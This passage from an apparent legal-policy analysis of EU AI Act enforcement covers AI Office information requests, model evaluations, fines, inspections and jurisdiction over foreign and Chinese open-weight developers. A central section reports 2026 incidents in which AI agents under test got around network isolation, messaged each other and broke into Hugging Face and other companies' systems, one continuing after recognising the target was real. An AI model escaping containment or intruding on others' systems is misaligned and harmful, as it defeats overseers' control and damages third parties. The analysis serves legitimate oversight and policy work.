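| Request for information (Article 91) | When it needs the information to assess compliance | To know the purpose and legal basis, and to ask for more time | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | To know the reasons, and to object to experts who are not independent | The same |
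| Corrective measures (Article 93) | When "necessary and appropriate" | To be heard, and to offer binding commitments | The same |
| Fine (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach | To see the file, reply and go to court | Forced collection |

The AI Office usually starts with informal talks. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a European Commission answer on the AI Act Service Desk, describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the preferred first step. If those talks are not enough, the AI Office can use its formal powers.

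### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for the documentation the Act requires a provider to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It does not have to suspect a breach. The request must give its purpose and legal basis, list the information wanted, set a deadline and state the fines for false or incomplete answers. The provider's lawyers or its EU representative may reply, but the provider remains responsible if its lawyers get something wrong.

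The Act sets no minimum time for a reply. The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let a provider ask for an extension before the deadline passes.

In August 2026, the AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, which the Digital Omnibus added to the rules for AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, although the Office can fine it for a misleading answer. If the Office makes the request by formal decision, the company must answer, and it can ask the Court of Justice to review the decision.

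Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. It requires the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't. Mondaq therefore describes these requests as legally binding. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, also said that answering would become mandatory in August 2026. A San Francisco laboratory that ignored a "simple" request about its model would take a serious risk, though it could argue in court that the title had misled it.

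### Testing the model

*Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to check compliance if the provider's answers were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the board that represents the member states. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing.

The Act mentions access through an API and to source code. The procedural regulation goes much further and lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did, so that the provider can't see which tests are being run on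 its model.

The Commission must request access by a decision that sets out the technical means and the deadline. The company can object to an expert who lacks independence, and the Commission must consider any contracts between the expert and AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must keep what they learn confidential. But the company has no right to choose the evaluators or to limit them to a version of the model with all its safeguards in place.

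If the San Francisco laboratory refuses, the Commission can fine it but has no way to take the weights from a server in Oregon. The Commission's testers could still buy access as ordinary customers, but they would see only the public version of the model, which might refuse the requests they most needed to test.

The Commission is preparing for fuller access to models. It is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced ones, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Their security would matter most if a company handed over its weights, because a leak from the Commission would be as damaging as one from the company.

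### Changes, restrictions and withdrawal

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the EU representative. It can also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Finally, it can ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

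The first category does not include Article 55, which contains the safety duties. If the laboratory's documents show that it never tested its model for loss of control, the Commission can fine it for that breach, but would need an evaluation that found a serious risk before it could make the laboratory add safeguards under Article 93. The power to restrict or withdraw a model has no such condition, so the most drastic measure has the fewest formal requirements. In practice, the Commission would still have to show that the measure was proportionate.

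Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation without a formal finding against them. The Act's preamble (reproduced by Springlex) also gives these providers the procedural rights in EU product-safety law, including written reasons and, unless the matter is too urgent, a hearing.

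In urgent cases, the procedural regulation allows the Commission to impose interim measures, including an order that keeps a model off the market. The Commission needs only a preliminary finding of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

A developer could challenge this power by arguing that a power to ban a model, even temporarily, belongs in the Act. The Commission wrote the procedural regulation itself, under articles that authorise it to arrange evaluations and to provide procedural safeguards for fines. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to seek a restriction, and that the regulation only provides a faster procedure. No court appears to have ruled on the point.

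### Inspections of AI systems

Before the Omnibus, the law firm Orrick (2024) noted that, unlike EU laws on digital platforms, the Act gave the Commission no direct power to interview model providers' staff or carry out inspections. The rules for models still don't give it these powers. The Omnibus gave the AI Office inspection powers only over the AI systems it supervises under *Article 75*, such as a laboratory's own agent.

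If the San Francisco laboratory sells its own agent in Europe and has an office in Dublin, officials investigating the agent can enter that office. Under Article 75a they can examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, the Irish authorities must help, with the police if necessary. A national judge may have to authorise the visit but cannot review whether the investigation is necessary.

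These powers to enter cover only premises "located in the Union", so officials can't demand entry to the headquarters in San Francisco. But they can order the company to preserve data and give them remote access to its system. Under Article 75a, officials may use the information only for the purposes of the Act, which include enforcing the rules for models. Documents found in Dublin during an inspection of the agent might therefore support a case about the underlying model, although the company could object if the inspection was a pretext.

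Even a company with an office in Europe may not cooperate. The Commission has provisionally accused the online marketplace Temu of leaving several requests unanswered and failing to cooperate actively with an unannounced inspection in Ireland in December 2025, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). That case falls under the EU's law on foreign subsidies, not the AI Act.

### How large a fine can be

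Under *Article 101*, the maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal when:

0.03 × turnover = €15 million, so turnover = €500 million

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of turnover for companies with turnover above €500 million, and €15 million for smaller ones. Fines for AI systems fall under Article 99, the general penalty clause, which limits fines for small and medium-sized firms to the lower of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Article 101 has no equivalent concession.

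| Company | Annual turnover | Maximum fine, model rules | Maximum fine, most rules on AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | €10 million | €15 million | €300,000 |
| Mid-sized developer | €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| Large laboratory | €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

The start-up could in theory be fined one and a half times its annual turnover for a breach that would cost the large laboratory at most 3% of its annual turnover. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it would be unlikely to demand the full amount from a small firm. It must also consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under a code of practice.

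Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. This assumes the Commission may count the whole group's turnover, which Article 101 does not state explicitly. Under the consolidated text of Article 101, refusing information or access carries the same 3% ceiling as other breaches. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for such refusals, but the 1% ceiling comes from Article 99 and applies to misleading information about AI systems.

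The 7% maximum given in some news reports applies to the practices banned by Article 5, according to *Article 99 penalties*, which reproduces the general penalty clause. The alternative ceiling for those practices is €35 million. The AI Office can fine a laboratory up to this maximum if the laboratory's own AI system breaks one of the bans, for instance by manipulating people in a way that causes significant harm. A laboratory that fails to test its model for dangerous behaviour faces the 3% ceiling.

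For AI systems, the Office can also charge a company for each day it refuses to cooperate. Article 75c sets the limit at 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for the large laboratory in the table. For model providers, Article 101 mentions daily penalties in explaining how to set their amount, but it does not expressly allow the Commission to impose them. If the laboratory kept refusing access to its model, the Commission might have to start another case and fine it again.

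Before it fines a company, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The procedural regulation limits the reply to 50 pages plus annexes. The company can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the rest of the evidence under confidentiality terms. If the Commission imposes a fine, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

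The Commission generally has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step in the investigation restarts the period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

### The first requests, in August 2026

The AI Office used Article 91 to request information from AI companies within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported them on 26 August, so Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late. The 29th was a Saturday, and Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, which may explain Mondaq's date.

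The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. On 1 September the Commission confirmed the number but not the companies' names or countries, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The Commission's spokesman said the questions concerned copyright and the safety and security of models.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first covered how developers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, whether outside experts test the models, and how developers monitor them after release. Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that some of the most advanced developers received these requests. The second set went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. These companies were asked for that summary and for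 an account of how they comply with EU copyright law. Mondaq applies the figure of more than 30 only to the second set, so the total may have been higher.

The copyright requests fit the Commission's stated approach of using formal powers when dialogue has not worked. The safety requests came after security incidents over the summer. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies asked for information.

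In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time that providers got their most advanced models under control, according to etailment. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any formal proceedings, evaluation, corrective measure or fine as a result of the requests. Four months is not long for an EU investigation. Christoph notes that the Commission opened its first cases under the Digital Services Act within months but imposed no fines in them during the first year.

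### Complaints and whistleblowers

Since the Office can't inspect a laboratory in California, it needs people who know what happens inside. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three confidential channels that opened with enforcement:

- a complaint tool, through which any person or organisation can report a provider of an AI system that the AI Office supervises
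- a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models
- a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model and want to report its provider

The public complaint tool covers AI systems but not models. A teacher in Lisbon could use it to report a laboratory for hiding that its own chatbot was a machine, but not for skipping safety tests on the underlying model.

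A software company that builds on the model could report this, because Article 89 gives it a right to complain about the model's provider. If the complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the company's views before closing them. But the company may hesitate to accuse the provider because it depends on the provider for its product.

An employee is more likely to know about skipped tests or a hidden incident. An engineer in San Francisco can use the whistleblower tool, but EU law can do little to protect her from dismissal. Her evidence could still help the Office ask the developer precise questions under Article 91, and a false reply would itself be grounds for a fine.

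### A fine against a company with nothing in Europe

Under the EU treaties, the Commission can enforce its fines through the ordinary courts of the member states. If the San Francisco laboratory doesn't pay, the Commission can seek to seize its property in the EU. Even if the laboratory has no staff in Europe, the Commission could also, in principle, go after money that customers in Paris or Warsaw owe it.

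If the company has no assets or customers in the EU, the Commission would need a foreign court to enforce a fine. American courts traditionally refuse to enforce foreign penalties, and California's law on recognising foreign money judgments excludes fines. The company's EU representative can receive letters and hand over documents, but the Commission cannot fine the representative instead, because Article 101 allows fines only on the provider.

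The case of Clearview AI, an American company, shows how little a fine can achieve against a developer outside Europe. It copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sold police forces a tool for searching them. Data-protection authorities in four EU countries found that this broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

| Authority | Announced | Fine or penalty |
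|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France, because Clearview had not shown that it obeyed the first decision | May 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

The total is €95.7 million. None of these authorities had publicly reported collecting any of it by October 2025, when the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. Clearview argued that it had no place of business or customers in the EU, and it called the Dutch decision unenforceable.

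The Dutch authority then said it would examine whether Clearview's directors were personally liable, and warned Dutch organisations that they could be fined for using the service. Sweden's regulator had already fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using it. Penalising users would be much harder under the AI Act's model rules, because a company that only uses a model has no duty to check whether the model's provider complies.

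Clearview had no European business to protect, so it is a poor guide to how a large AI laboratory would behave. Google is a better comparison because it does have one. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large platforms, and in September Google changed its search results so that they no longer favoured its other services, according to etailment. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to companies across Europe, so they have more in common with Google than with Clearview. A small foreign developer that gives its model away or has left the European market is more likely to act as Clearview did.

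Even an uncollected fine can have some effect. The Commission has five years to enforce a final decision, but each attempt to collect restarts that period, with no stated maximum, unlike the time limit for imposing a fine. If a developer ignored a fine and later opened an office in Paris, the Commission could still try to collect it.

### Whether blocking access works better

For a company with European customers, losing the market can cost more than the largest possible fine. Suppose the large laboratory earns a fifth of its €20 billion annual turnover, or €4 billion, in the EU. A two-month withdrawal would cost it about €667 million in sales, more than the maximum fine of €600 million.

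Italy tested a similar threat in 2023, when OpenAI had a representative in Europe but no office in the EU. At the end of March, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. The same authority fined Clearview €20 million, but the fine produced no comparable change.

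A hosted model is also easy to switch off. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that the American government had made it suspend two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds, and the Commission had to assess what this meant for users in Europe, as The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reported. The order came from the company's own government, which can enforce its decisions at the company's headquarters.

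The Commission is in a weaker position because, under Article 93, it relies on the provider to withdraw the model. The penalty for refusing is a fine, so a company that can safely ignore fines can also ignore a request to withdraw its model. The model rules give the Commission no express power to order an internet provider or a cloud company to block the model instead.

The rules for AI systems offer a way around this. Article 75a gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority under the EU's general product-safety rules. Under those product-safety rules, an authority can order internet companies to restrict access to a seller's website or app if a product poses a serious risk and nothing else works. The Office could try to block a laboratory's own chatbot or agent this way without the laboratory's cooperation. Some users would still reach it through a virtual private network,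 which disguises their location, but most business customers would probably stop paying for a service they could not lawfully buy.

Blocking also harms people who have done nothing wrong. If a hospital in Ghent and a software company in Munich rely on the San Francisco laboratory's model, a withdrawal would disrupt their work immediately, while a fine would not. The Commission would have to weigh that damage against the danger, and its own dependence on American models makes the threat less believable for a minor breach. A fine is the more proportionate penalty for late paperwork, but when a model is causing serious harm, a restriction can stop new use through the provider's service, which a fine alone cannot do.

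Neither penalty would do much against a company that has no European customers and whose agent breaks into European computers from abroad. The agent could still break in if the company were barred from selling in Europe or its website were blocked there.

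## Does the law cover an agent that escapes during testing?

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking. It had not sold these agents to anyone or told them to attack Hugging Face. Anthropic then discovered that its own models had broken into the systems of three other organisations, also during tests. The AI Act exempts testing before a model is on the market, so lawyers disagree about whether the Act applied to either company's tests.

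### What the companies reported

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, during training runs for research models that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had cut many of the agents off from the internet and from one another, but they found ways around both restrictions and began leaving each other messages. A team at OpenAI saw some of this behaviour in late May, but the managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI repaired the damaged service and resumed testing.

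The tests asked agents to exploit flaws in software. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and agents stuck on those tasks looked for the answers elsewhere. Starting on 9 July, they entered an application on Modal, a cloud platform, and then Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, and the company disclosed its role two days later.

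Hugging Face traced about 17,600 actions by the agents and found no effect on its customers' other models and datasets, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. OpenAI has said it was not running its usual monitoring of models' written reasoning during these tests. The company believes this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

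In response to the news, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, the earliest in April. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner, the test machines had internet access, although the models' instructions said otherwise. The models therefore mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise, at least at first.

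- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its data. It continued after recognising that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems, and through one of them the model got into a security company's infrastructure.
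- An internal research model broke into a third company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic has not named the three organisations. The two it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. Anthropic stresses that none of its models deliberately tried to leave the test environment, and "escape" describes OpenAI's case better. But the legal problem is much the same, because in both cases a model under test entered someone else's computers.

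Google disclosed another case on 18 September, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, has also mentioned incidents at Meta and at independent organisations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico.

### The exemption and the dispute over it

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models from the Act "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The only exception is testing in real-world conditions, which the Act covers.

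The Commission has described its position on unreleased models in at least two ways. In September it told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies from the start of a model's main pre-training run until the model is retired. In October a Commission official said, according to Punto Informatico, that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example. Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, similarly said that month that the Commission could act against any provider "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market, The New Indian Express reported.

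The difference affects what counts as a breach. If the duties run from pre-training, OpenAI had to assess the risk of an escape before it started the tests, and a poor assessment would have been a breach even if no agent had got out. If the Act applies only after an escape, OpenAI had no such duty, and the Commission could object only to what the company did afterwards, for instance if it reported the incident too late. According to Bloomberg, people familiar with the inquiry said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would be a breach only on the September view.

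Several lawyers think the Act does not cover the tests on either view. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports their argument that the research exemption applies to testing, and Hardwareluxx describes a similar opinion among specialists. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is more cautious. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around when a product enters the market, and that there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then. Herbosch, a member of the AI Office's scientific panel, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable under the Act.

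Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, share the sceptical lawyers' reading of the law but consider the result a defect. In their letter, they warn of "legislative gaps". They argue that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and leave Europeans "unprotected", The New Indian Express reported. They also object to the EU's decision to drop its plans for AI liability rules. The Commission rejects their reading of the Act.

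The letter puts the Commission in an awkward position, because a company's lawyers could quote it in court. It would carry little legal weight, because judges interpret the text that Parliament and the member states adopted, and a negotiator's statement two years later is not part of that text.

### Whether an escape counts as real-world testing

The simplest way to bring the incidents under the Act would be through the exception in Article 2(8) for testing in real-world conditions. One could argue that the tests took place in such conditions because the agents acted on real companies' computers.

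The escape is hard to fit within the Act's definition of real-world testing, which covers the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment". The tester must aim to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. This suggests a deliberate trial, such as a hospital trying out diagnostic software on its patients. OpenAI meant to keep its agents in a closed environment and was not checking whether they complied with European law.

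The argument is a little stronger against Anthropic, because its test machines were connected to the internet from the start. Its models were therefore never in a fully simulated environment, whatever the company believed. But Anthropic did not mean to test on real companies either, and the definition refers to a system's intended purpose.

Even if the exception applied, the Commission would gain little, because removing the exemption does not create a duty. The Act's detailed rules on real-world testing concern high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and do not cover a hacking test of a general-purpose model. The Commission would still have to show that the safety duties in Article 55 applied to the model.

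### Were the models already on sale in Europe?

The exemption ends once a model is on the market. Five models took part in the incidents, and their commercial status differed.

| Model | Part in the incidents | Availability at the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "Internal Model 1" | Carried out most of the intrusion into Hugging Face | Internal only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset | Apparently on sale |
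| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached a company's database | On sale from 16 April; date of the test not public |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded the malicious package | At most a limited group of partners |
| Anthropic's research model | Broke into one company's application, then stopped | Internal only |

Fortune (2026) reported that one of the two OpenAI models was not yet public, which implies that the other was. In July, The Next Web described Sol as OpenAI's flagship. Tech Jack Solutions gives a release date for Opus 4.7, but Anthropic has not published a date for each incident, so the model may have entered the company's systems before or after it went on sale. Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice* describes Mythos 5 as available to a limited number of partners, and none of them is known to have been in the EU. Anthropic's third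 model was a research model not intended for general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

Selling a model in the United States is not enough to bring it under the Act. The Commission could easily say which model versions are available in the EU, but Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that it declined to comment.

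If OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe in July, as seems likely for its flagship, Article 2(8) did not exempt the tests of that model. OpenAI could argue that it was testing a version with reduced safeguards, which it had never sold. But the Commission's rule is that all versions from one large pre-training run are a single model, so the tested version would be the same model as the one on sale.

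The same rule might cover Internal Model 1. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and as the product of a new reinforcement-learning run, but does not say which pre-trained model that run started from. The Commission could treat Internal Model 1 as a version of a product already on the market if the run started from the pre-trained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, but not if OpenAI pre-trained it separately. The AI Office can ask for this information, which may matter more than any argument about escapes in deciding whether the Act covers the model.

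OpenAI could still challenge this non-binding rule in court, or use it to delay compliance. If the shared pre-training run had produced a model that OpenAI sold in Europe before August 2025, all the versions would have until August 2027 to comply.

### Do the safety duties cover development?

If a model was not yet on sale, the Commission has to rely on its claim that the duties apply throughout the model's life. The Act's text supports that claim more than its critics suggest. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that "may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. The word "development" would have little purpose if the duties began only at release.

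The Act's preamble also suggests that the law covers models before release. Under Recital 114, providers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" and take measures throughout its life. Under Recital 115, they should file a report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The duty to notify the Commission of a model can also arise before training starts.

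But Article 55 applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A provider is someone who develops a model and places it on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Under a literal reading of these definitions, Internal Model 1 was not a general-purpose model and OpenAI was not its provider.

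One reading gives effect to both sets of words. A company that intends to release a model must manage the risks of developing it, because it will have to show at release that it did. If it never releases the model, the duties never apply. On this reading, the members of Parliament overstate the gap, since the Act covers much of commercial models' development and all testing of models already on sale. But they are right about models that a laboratory keeps for itself, and one such model did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

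The result is hard to defend as policy. A laboratory that held a model back because it was too dangerous to sell would have no European safety duties for it, even while its own staff ran it with fewer safeguards than customers get. The Commission can fairly argue that a law meant to prevent loss of control should cover such a model. Courts do consider a law's purpose, but they would have to weigh it against an express exemption and a definition that repeats that exemption.

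The available remedies also work poorly for unreleased models, because restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model has little effect if it was never on the market. OpenAI says it has already locked away the weights of Internal Model 1. Harshvardhan Pandit, the Dublin researcher, told Soares that a provider could also say it had shut down one model and moved on to another. He would rather regulators specify the safeguards they might require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

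### Must the harm fall inside the EU?

For a model on the European market, the Act can apply wherever the harm occurs. Article 55 requires the provider to assess risks "at Union level", and a provider that never considers whether its agent might attack a hospital's network breaches that duty before any attack happens. If the agent then attacks a hospital in Sydney, the incident is still evidence that the assessment was poor.

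Article 2(8) contains no test based on a model's effect on the EU market. Such an effect would be essential only for an unreleased model, on the theory that the Act starts to apply when the model escapes and affects that market. EU competition law does cover some conduct abroad because of its effects in Europe, but the courts developed that rule for competition law, and the AI Act has its own scope clause.

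The nearest support is Recital 97, under which the model rules can cover internal use that affects people's rights. The Commission could argue that an internal model meets this condition once it takes personal data about people in the EU. This test would be narrower than one based on market effect. The argument would also stretch the recital, because OpenAI was not using the model to take anyone's data when its agents broke out.

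The evidence of effects in Europe is also uneven. Hugging Face is American, although Europeans use it. OpenAI says its agents collected Hugging Face credentials across four unnamed regions. Anthropic has not said where the three organisations in its case are. According to Bloomberg, the Commission asked both companies whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. It apparently needed more evidence, even though its official had already used Hugging Face as the example of an effect on the EU market.

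In the clearest European case, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July. EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* reports that four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which also tried to exploit security flaws in the site. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, and two days later the Commission said it had received a report from the company.

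The site was German, but the harm was slight. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable damage. It adds that neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said whether the agents ran on a model that was on the market. The other incident caused serious damage, but its effect in Europe is uncertain, so the Commission has no incident that combines serious damage with a definite European effect.

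A company may file a report as a precaution, so OpenAI's report on the German site does not prove that it accepts the Commission's reading. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, in May, in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Euractiv noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

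### The inquiry so far

By 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began, the Commission was in contact with both companies, and an official said it would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally", according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 11 September, after the AI Office had sent its first general requests for information, a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, and Regnier said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

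According to the European Commission, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October, where it also discussed how well people can monitor models and whether AI might come to improve itself. Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin, citing Euronews, wrote that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent each company a request for information.

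Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, although the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 5 December, the Commission does not appear to have announced any proceedings.

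Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found a breach. The easiest breach to argue would probably concern the models on sale. The Commission could argue that OpenAI, as the provider of GPT-5.6 Sol, failed to assess what that model might do when run with reduced safeguards alongside other agents. OpenAI admits in its own report that it missed early warnings and did not run its monitoring, which would help to prove this. A similar case against Anthropic would depend on whether Opus 4.7 was already on sale when it entered the company's database.

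The Commission could also rely on the Code of Practice, which both companies have signed. Pandit recommends checking whether the companies kept their commitments to reassess risks after serious incidents and add safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable. Those commitments also apply during development, but a voluntary code cannot bring a model within the Act's scope.

The dates also make a fine harder to impose. The duties on model providers began in August 2025, but the article on fines took effect only on 2 August 2026, after the incidents at Hugging Face and the three organisations. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence, so OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that no fine applied in July. The Commission could answer that an inadequate risk assessment is a continuing breach that lasted beyond 2 August. That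 would be harder to prove against a company that had already changed its practices, and by late August OpenAI had paused some of its training and tightened its monitoring. The Commission could fine a company for a misleading reply to its questions without this difficulty, because the company would have given the reply after the power to fine began.

### What a decision or a court ruling would settle

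If the Commission found a breach, its decision would show which theory it had chosen. The decision would bind only the company concerned, but other laboratories would learn from it whether they had to secure their tests before release or only report escapes afterwards. A decision limited to GPT-5.6 Sol would be easier to defend in court but would not settle whether the Act covers a model that nobody outside the laboratory can use.

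Only the EU courts can settle that question, and a ruling is probably years away because a company can normally challenge a final decision but not the opening of proceedings. The judges could accept that the duties run from pre-training, even for a model that never goes on sale. A laboratory with customers in Europe would then have to manage the risk of an escape in all its work on models with systemic risk. If the judges instead held that the exemption lasts until a model is on the market, there would be the gap that Benifei and his colleagues describe, and a laboratory could test its most powerful internal model with no duties under the Act. The judges could also adopt the Commission's narrower test, but they would then have to decide what kind of effect is enough and whether defacing a little-used German website qualifies.

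The case may never get that far, because OpenAI or Anthropic could settle by offering binding commitments. OpenAI already has measures it could offer. It now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever it trains or tests the model with tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it is building more isolated test environments. A settlement could make testing safer within months, but other developers would still not know whether the Act applied to their tests. Parliament and the member states could resolve this by amending Article 2(8) to cover tests of models with systemic risk, but the Commission is unlikely to propose that while it maintains that the Act already covers those tests.

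## Can the rules be applied to Chinese open-weight models?

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change without asking. The AI Act applies to these companies once they place a model on the EU market, which includes uploading it to a public repository. But the Act's model rules are addressed to the developer, who may have little business in Europe and loses control of the model on release. The developer cannot then switch it off, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers.

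### How widely Europe uses them

There appears to be no published figure for how much of Europe's AI use depends on Chinese models. The best data are worldwide and come from Hugging Face, the repository that OpenAI's agents broke into. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of its downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers, according to a Stanford analysis described in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. In September 2025, 63% of the new fine-tuned models on the site (models adapted by further training) were based on a Chinese model.

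Downloads are a rough guide to use, because a single download can serve a million customers or none, but some European companies are known to use Chinese models. Siemens uses models from DeepSeek and Z.ai alongside American and French ones, according to Realtid's *Företag i väst väljer kinesisk AI*. The German search engine Ecosia replaced OpenAI's models with the French company Mistral's in May 2026. In October it dropped Mistral for open models including Alibaba's Qwen, Z.ai's GLM and Moonshot AI's Kimi, as Observator News' *UE testează modele chinezești de inteligență artificială* reported. Ecosia said the change roughly halved its costs and improved its service.

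Chinese open-weight models attract companies partly because they are cheaper to run. A security specialist quoted in ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?* puts the saving at 60% to 90%. The models also offer more control, because a company that runs a model on its own servers keeps it even if a foreign government suspends access, as the American government did with two Anthropic models in June.

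The models are also close to the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cyber abilities at six to seven months. A dangerous skill that first appears in a closed American model in spring could therefore appear in a freely downloadable model by autumn.

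### What the developers have done so far

None of the 21 companies on the European Commission's list of full signatories to the Code of Practice is Chinese. No Chinese developer appears to have announced an authorised representative under the Act or published a summary of its training data in the form the Commission requires. A developer may still have appointed a representative, because the appointment need not be public.

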